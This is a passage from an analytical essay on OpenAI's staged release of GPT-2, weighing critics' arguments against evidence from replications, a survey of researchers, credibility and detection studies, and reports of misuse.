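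OpenAI lacked enough evidence of both kinds. "Cameron" recalled a colleague on OpenAI's policy team warning in April 2019, two months after the announcement, that they were "nowhere near where we need to be" in having enough research to make good decisions. That warning largely confirms the EFF's complaint.

In May OpenAI announced that it was forming research partnerships, and by August OpenAI had named four:

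| Partner | Subject |
|---|---|
| Cornell University | How readily people believe disinformation written by language models |
| Middlebury Institute of International Studies | How terrorists and extremists might misuse GPT-2 |
| University of Oregon | Biases in GPT-2 |
| University of Texas at Austin | Whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model |

According to Solaiman and colleagues' summary of the terms, OpenAI's partners could use the model only for purposes listed in their agreement, and could not pass it on or use it commercially. They had to update OpenAI on their research every four weeks and send it any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher. They could not publish without OpenAI's written approval, which OpenAI could withhold only on safety grounds. Partners had unlimited liability, while OpenAI's was "significantly limited".

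The safety veto follows from the scheme's purpose, since a paper on how to misuse GPT-2 could help people misuse it. But it meant that researchers studying the risks of OpenAI's model needed OpenAI's permission to publish their findings. Unlimited liability is a heavy demand on a university, and may be one reason the negotiations were, in OpenAI's word, "extensive".

Some researchers could not get the access they needed. Grover's lead author, whose team built a system that writes and detects fake news, told Shevlane that OpenAI had offered them only a demonstration of one of the middle-sized models, without its weights or any way to change how it chose its words. His team built its own model, as did the students behind OpenGPT-2, who had also failed to get access. Limiting access therefore gave these researchers a reason to make the copies OpenAI was trying to delay.

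Shevlane found that the "vast majority" of AI researchers had the same access as anyone else in the world, so they had to wait for the public releases. This reversed the field's usual practice, in which researchers share work with each other and the public can download it too. Many researchers seem to have taken offence. OpenAI named its partners on 20 August and published the 774-million-parameter model in the same announcement, which reduced the partners' advantage. Only the full model remained reserved for them, for another eleven weeks.

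Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, was less critical, arguing that by sharing the model with trusted participants, OpenAI had "minimized" the advantage that closed publication gives large research institutions over small ones. This assessment is too generous, because the scheme had four partners. For comparison, Shevlane notes that nearly 500 organisations had papers at a single machine-learning conference in 2020.

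Solaiman and colleagues were more candid about the scheme's limits, acknowledging that each agreement took detailed negotiation. They suggested that laboratories could vet researchers once and give them access to several models. They also wrote that private sharing "should not excessively harm researchers with limited computing resources", which was close to Anandkumar's point. But they warned that every additional partner makes a leak more likely. Giving the model to academics in general, as the EFF proposed, would therefore have come close to publishing it.

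Researchers who wanted access often argued that they would use it to find defences. "Samwell", who worked at a large academic laboratory, was unconvinced, and told Shevlane that nobody would expect giving everyone early nuclear technology to produce good defences against nuclear weapons. Shevlane also doubts that openness always helps defenders more than attackers, but still concludes that staged release was weaker because it involved so few outside researchers. Outside researchers had far more capacity to study the model than OpenAI's staff did.

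### The example to other laboratories

The EFF thought the wider danger was that companies would follow OpenAI. Companies already have reasons to keep their data and code to themselves, and they publish partly because other researchers expect it. If a respected nonprofit stopped publishing, companies might decide they could too, and the EFF feared that research would come to resemble "an arms race between corporate giants". Hugh Zhang likewise thought OpenAI's record of openness had inspired other laboratories and that its new policy might discourage them from being open.

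OpenAI hardly disputed that it was setting an example, since that was part of the purpose. Brundage told Vincent that safety concerns would probably lead OpenAI to limit publication again. OpenAI hoped others would start to consider risks before publishing, while its critics expected them to use safety as a convenient excuse for withholding their work.

Organisations other than OpenAI were also becoming more cautious about publishing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, had stopped publishing its research by default in November 2018. In a 2019 policy paper quoted by Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019) in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, Google said it generally shared its research, but only after reviewing the potential for abuse. Whittlestone and Ovadya accept that less openness could give a few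 wealthy groups and nations disproportionate control over AI. They suggest that established procedures for deciding what to publish could reduce this danger, partly by stopping laboratories from using the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy.

AI research had no such common procedure in February 2019. In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a consortium of companies, academics and civil-society groups, held a dinner to discuss one. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley's *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research* (2019), the guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. According to Shevlane, they could not agree whether companies should check for malicious uses before publishing. However, one guest, a leader at a major industry laboratory, left keen to look into adding such a check.

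OpenAI's later secrecy about GPT-4 fits the critics' prediction, but the company had commercial reasons for secrecy by then, so this doesn't show that the GPT-2 decision changed the field's culture.

### Did most researchers agree with the critics?

Whittlestone and Ovadya described the AI community as divided, with many prominent researchers strongly critical. Howard described more opposition among academics who work on language. None of the three counted opinions, and angry people are more likely to post about the decision.

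Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues provide better evidence in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). (This is Baobao Zhang, a political scientist, not Hugh Zhang.) Between 16 September and 13 October 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the full model, they emailed survey invitations to 3,030 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. 524 researchers (17%) completed at least part of the survey.

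The survey asked how openly researchers should share seven parts of their work. Each respondent rated a random three of the seven on a six-step scale from "it doesn't matter" to "it must be shared every time". While 84% chose the strictest answer for a high-level description of the methods, only 22% did so for the trained model, the lowest figure for any of the seven. On average, respondents thought that researchers should be encouraged, but not required, to share code, training data and trained models. The survey found no significant difference between academics and people in industry, although Anandkumar's argument might suggest that academics would be stricter.

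A majority of respondents agreed (20% strongly and 39% somewhat) that research institutions should have a strong norm or policy of seriously discussing the ethics of publishing a piece of work before they publish it. People who knew more about AI safety, or wanted the field to give it higher priority, were more likely to agree.

Respondents could give these answers without approving of what OpenAI did. The second-strictest answer was that researchers "need a very strong reason not to share", and someone could choose it and still find OpenAI's reason too weak. A supporter of review could also think, like the EFF, that OpenAI had consulted too few people. Respondents also got only three questions each, so at most about 225 people can have rated the trained model. They were more likely than non-respondents to work in academia, and their publications tended to have less impact, though Zhang and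 colleagues saw no sign of worrying bias overall.

So the critics did not speak for the majority if they meant that researchers must always publish their trained models. They may have spoken for it if they meant only that OpenAI should have released GPT-2, but the survey had no question about that. It did include one about how far respondents trusted various organisations to develop AI in the public interest. Seven months after the GPT-2 announcement, OpenAI was among the more trusted companies, with DeepMind, Google and Microsoft.

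## What replications and misuse studies showed

Critics also called the decision futile because they expected other groups to build an equally capable model soon. Some added that the delay would hinder defenders more than attackers. There is better evidence on the charge of futility than on the others. Several groups built such models between May and September 2019, and researchers inside and outside OpenAI studied what people could do with them.

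### Howard's case for release

Howard first estimated the cost of copying GPT-2. Its predecessor had taken a month to train on eight graphics chips. The full GPT-2 model had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 chips for a month. Amazon rented out eight-chip servers for $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten of them would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Someone willing to wait ten months could instead buy eight chips and a machine to hold them for about $20,000.

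Howard thought other organisations would need at least a couple of months to catch up, and he welcomed the time to prepare. But anyone without about $100,000 to spend would have to do without the model, while a foreign government, the attacker he feared most, could easily pay. The only practical defence he could see was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation, and he thought this would work best if everyone affected had them. Withholding the model could therefore hurt defenders more than attackers. Howard made this case for release because nobody had yet made it carefully, but he wrote "Frankly, I don't know" about whether OpenAI should release the model.

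OpenAI claimed only that withholding GPT-2 would gain time, so whether the decision was futile depends on how much time it gained and whether defenders needed the weights to use that time.

### The replications

A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI started work in April and announced its model, Grover, in late May. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) describes a network with the same design as GPT-2 and up to 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 120 GB of news articles. The user supplies details such as a headline, date and publication, and Grover writes a matching article, which makes it easier than GPT-2 to steer towards a particular false story.

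The team published its training code, the smaller models and detectors, and gave the largest model to researchers who asked for it. More than 30 research teams had received it by the time Rowan Zellers, the lead author, wrote *Why We Released Grover* (2019) for The Gradient. The vetting was light; Zellers told Shevlane that he searched online for each applicant's name. In September the team published the largest model too, reasoning that similar ones were already available.

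Zellers argued that Grover posed little danger for the moment, because propagandists need text that stays on message and directing Grover to produce it would take a lot of human labour. He added that a serious adversary could afford to train a bigger model. He admitted that his team had set its access rules unilaterally; the EFF had said much the same about OpenAI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's gradual approach but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

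In June, Connor Leahy, the undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had replicated the full model. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* he estimated spending about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. Google gave him the computing resources for training, which he valued at about $43,000. He told Shevlane that OpenAI's secrecy was part of the attraction because it had made GPT-2 "something magical, something scary". He planned to publish the weights on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to.

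Jack Clark and some of GPT-2's authors called Leahy and described possible misuse in more detail than the announcement had. Leahy took the danger more seriously afterwards, but still leaned towards publishing. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute then changed his mind with a different argument. Shlegeris was worried about far more powerful systems than GPT-2, which he didn't expect to do much harm itself. He wanted laboratories to get used to delaying a release when they had doubts, without other researchers punishing them for it. Leahy did not want to become the "famous case" of the first person to break that norm, so he did not release his model.

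Leahy's model turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2. Its corrected perplexity score on LAMBADA was 109, against GPT-2's 8.6, and Leahy doubted that it was even as dangerous as OpenAI's smallest version. Before this came out, Zellers had argued on Twitter that a replication by an undergraduate reflected badly on staged release. Leahy's failure weakens that argument only slightly. Zellers told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right and could probably have fixed the model with more data and another month.

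On 22 August, two days after OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, put the weights of a 1.5-billion-parameter model online. *OpenGPT-2* states that neither student had worked on language models before. They adapted Grover's code and collected their own set of web pages linked from Reddit. Shevlane reports that the model's scores generally fell between those of OpenAI's two largest versions. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that many others could do the same, and that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text.

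In September the software company Salesforce released CTRL, which at 1.63 billion parameters was slightly larger than GPT-2. Users could steer it with codes, such as one for text in the style of Reddit's conspiracy-theory forum. Some researchers had thought GPT-2 was poorly suited to misuse because it was hard to control, and CTRL reduced that difficulty.

*CTRL* (2019) explains why Salesforce's researchers released their model. They argued that science depends on openness and replication, and that history shows scientists' voluntary moratoriums are a poor way to govern technologies with many uses. They asked experts at the Partnership on AI to review the release and tried to imagine how people might misuse the model. They also published a code of conduct, which they admitted had no legal force, and an address where users could report how they were using the model.

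A companion paper, *Pretrained AI Models* (Varshney, Keskar and Socher, 2019), makes a longer case against self-restraint. It observes that AI researchers compete to top the same public rankings, and argues that people in such a race can't judge its risks objectively. It adds that merely knowing something is possible often spurs others more than a detailed description would. Both points count against relying on OpenAI's judgement, but the first applies equally to a company deciding to publish, and outside review only partly addresses it.

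### Why the cost estimates differ

The estimates run from under $10,000 to $500,000, mostly because they measure different things.

| Source | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Howard | $50,000 to $100,000 | A month on rented chips, with or without trial and error |
| Howard | $20,000 | Buying eight chips and a machine, then training for ten months |
| Zellers and colleagues | $35,000 | A two-week training run ($25,000) and the data ($10,000) |
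| Leahy, in Shevlane | $43,000 | Donated computing for his project |
| Gokaslan and colleagues | $50,000 | One training run at cloud prices |
| Gokaslan, in Shevlane | $500,000 | Donated computing for ten models |
| Gokaslan, in Shevlane | Under $10,000 | One slow training run of more than a month |

Gokaslan's figures of $50,000 and $500,000 are consistent, because he and Cohen trained ten models with different settings at $50,000 each. The first model was the best, so most of the computing was wasted. They soon removed the larger figure from their post because they thought it misleading. The lowest estimate assumes that someone already knows the right settings and can wait.

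The students paid almost none of this themselves. Google gave free computing to the Brown students and Leahy, and helped the Grover and CTRL teams. Gokaslan told Shevlane that Google wanted researchers to publish work that showed off its specialised chips, which for a while were by far the easiest way to train a model of this size. After the publicity around Leahy, Google's staff asked the Brown students to release their model quietly. Withholding GPT-2's weights couldn't stop a company with hardware to sell from helping people train their own models, though a spammer would probably not have received the same help.

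### The companies that waited

In August OpenAI said it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Lipton was therefore right that other laboratories could soon match GPT-2, but none of these groups had yet published a full-size model.

Hugging Face, which then made conversational software, wrote in May that it would not release a bigger model until OpenAI did. One of its staff told Shevlane that releasing one first would have been unfair to OpenAI, whose work the company had borrowed from heavily, and that it expected OpenAI to release the model soon anyway. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, published only a 345-million-parameter version of its own text generator. It thought people were exaggerating the risk of fake news, but followed OpenAI out of "respect for our colleagues".

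Nvidia, which makes graphics chips, trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters and published the training code without the weights. "Cameron", the senior OpenAI staff member, told Shevlane that Nvidia wanted to avoid bad publicity. Shevlane could not get an interview with the model's creators, so this explanation comes only from Cameron. Gokaslan thought that even without the weights, a high-school student with enough money could use Nvidia's code to train such a model.

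A developer could wait to publish out of fairness, courtesy or fear of bad press without believing that GPT-2 was dangerous. OpenAI had made it awkward for companies to publish, which deterred those with reputations to protect and managers who could block a release. Students were less easily deterred. Leahy thought the mystery put off established researchers but made the project "much cooler" for him.

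### How much time OpenAI gained

OpenAI released the full model 264 days after announcing it. Nobody could download a comparable model for the first 189 days, until OpenGPT-2 became publicly available 75 days before the full release. CTRL and the largest Grover model were also available from September.

The 189 days, a little over six months, fall within Shevlane's estimate of four to seven months. Four months makes sense if an attacker could have persuaded Zellers to share Grover or trained a model with his code, and seven months fits the releases in September. Both are longer than the "month or two" that an assistant professor at New York University had predicted one person with enough computing power would need.

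Shevlane calls staged release "a partial success" because it delayed the spread of such models and several groups followed OpenAI's example, though others knowingly undermined it. This is a fair judgement of the delay, which achieved much less in its last 75 days than in its first 189. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models contributed to OpenAI's decision to release its own. Whether the delay did any good is a separate question that depends on how dangerous the model was and what people learned in the meantime.

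### Whether readers believed the text

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University supplied some of the missing evidence on whether readers would believe GPT-2's false news. In a first study, which OpenAI summarised in August, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate how a disinformation campaign might work, so the result reflects human selection as well as the model's output.

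For the November report by Solaiman and colleagues, the Cornell researchers had about 200 readers rate the credibility of text from each of three sizes of GPT-2. The average score out of 10 was 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI took the small gain between the last two sizes as a reason to release the full model. The result also suggests that withholding the full model after August did little to protect readers, since a version almost as believable was already public.

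Grover's results were more worrying. Zellers and colleagues paid online workers to rate several kinds of articles, 100 of each, with three workers per article. When Grover rewrote articles from propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness score rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Grover's imitations of ordinary news scored lower than real news articles. The workers judged whether an article read as if it came from a trustworthy source, which is largely a matter of style, and the study did not test whether the articles changed anyone's beliefs.

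### Whether defenders needed the weights

The best evidence for Howard's argument about defence came from Grover's detector. Zellers and colleagues trained it on 5,000 articles generated by Grover, then tested it on a set of articles, half written by people and half by the largest Grover model. It classified 92% correctly, compared with 73% for the best existing detectors. The researchers concluded that defenders need access to strong generators.

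Their explanation starts with how the program picks words. At each step it discards the least likely words and chooses among the rest, which together carry a share p of the probability. People use unlikely words now and then. If the model's probabilities describe human writing well, the chance that a person writes n words without once using a discarded one is:

pⁿ

If a generator picks only from the most likely words, up to a combined probability of 0.96, a 500-word human-written article has about a one in 700 million chance of containing none of the words the generator discards. The absence of unlikely words therefore reveals machine-written text, but a detector has to estimate which words the generator discards. A detector built from the same model can do this best.

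Detection accuracy fell below 81% when the generator was larger than the detector. When trained on only a few examples from the largest Grover, the detector did no better than guessing, but adding examples from a smaller Grover raised its accuracy to about 78%. This finding somewhat favours OpenAI, which had published smaller versions of GPT-2 that anyone could use to train detectors.

OpenAI's detector also weakens the claim that defenders needed the weights. Solaiman and colleagues built it from RoBERTa, a model that does not generate text, and it recognised the full GPT-2 model's output with about 95% accuracy. It did better than a detector of similar size built from GPT-2. They needed many samples of GPT-2's output to train it, and OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May. Researchers still had some use for the weights, because attackers can fine-tune a model or change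 how it picks words, and defenders need to test the same methods. OpenAI found that fine-tuning made detection less accurate.

Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector used alone. Suppose a website receives a million posts, of which 10,000 are machine-written, and the detector correctly classifies 95% of each kind. It will catch 9,500 machine-written posts and wrongly flag 49,500 human ones, so only about 16% of the posts it flags will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, that figure rises to about 91%. OpenAI thought a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, and wanted people to combine detectors with human judgement and information about where a text came from.

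Shevlane also raises practical doubts. Websites would have to run everything their users wrote through a detector, and might not want to pay for it. Users might object to the surveillance. Future models might also write so much like people that no detector could tell the difference. In November, OpenAI had already found larger models' writing more difficult to detect, and it expected the trend to continue. Zellers accepted that detectors were not a complete answer, since platforms have to adopt them and the public has to care whether news is real.

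### What the lack of observed misuse means

For the report by Solaiman and colleagues, researchers at the Middlebury Institute tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 by fine-tuning it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing. The resulting models produced propaganda for each ideology. Detectors performed poorly on this text, although they could still give an expert grounds for suspicion. The experiment supports OpenAI's concern about the weights in particular, since the method depends on fine-tuning.

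OpenAI also looked for actual misuse, and in November it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code, instructions or actual cases. It acknowledged that it could not know about every threat. According to Solaiman and colleagues, the people discussing misuse online showed little technical understanding, while well-funded groups such as state-backed hackers are much harder to observe. Howard had feared these well-funded groups most.

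Finding little misuse does not help decide between the two sides, because both of their explanations predict it. GPT-2 may never have been much use to propagandists or spammers, or the delay may have kept a dangerous model from them, at least until August.

The period after 22 August is more informative, because anyone could then download a model close to the full one. If the delay had been the main thing preventing misuse, misuse should have appeared once the delay ended. OpenAI still reported none 75 days later, which counts in favour of the critics who thought the company had overestimated the danger. But 75 days is a short time for a campaign to be planned, carried out and exposed. Altman later described the worry as misplaced, which also fits the critics' view, though this was a judgement in hindsight and not a new measurement.

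Zellers and OpenAI both suggested that GPT-2 might have been too weak to attract misuse. In The Gradient, Zellers wrote that neither GPT-2 nor Grover could sustain a human-quality news article over several paragraphs. OpenAI thought people would be more likely to misuse text generators once their output became more reliable and coherent. If they were right, the fact that little misuse was seen in those months of 2019 is very weak evidence about the models that followed GPT-2.
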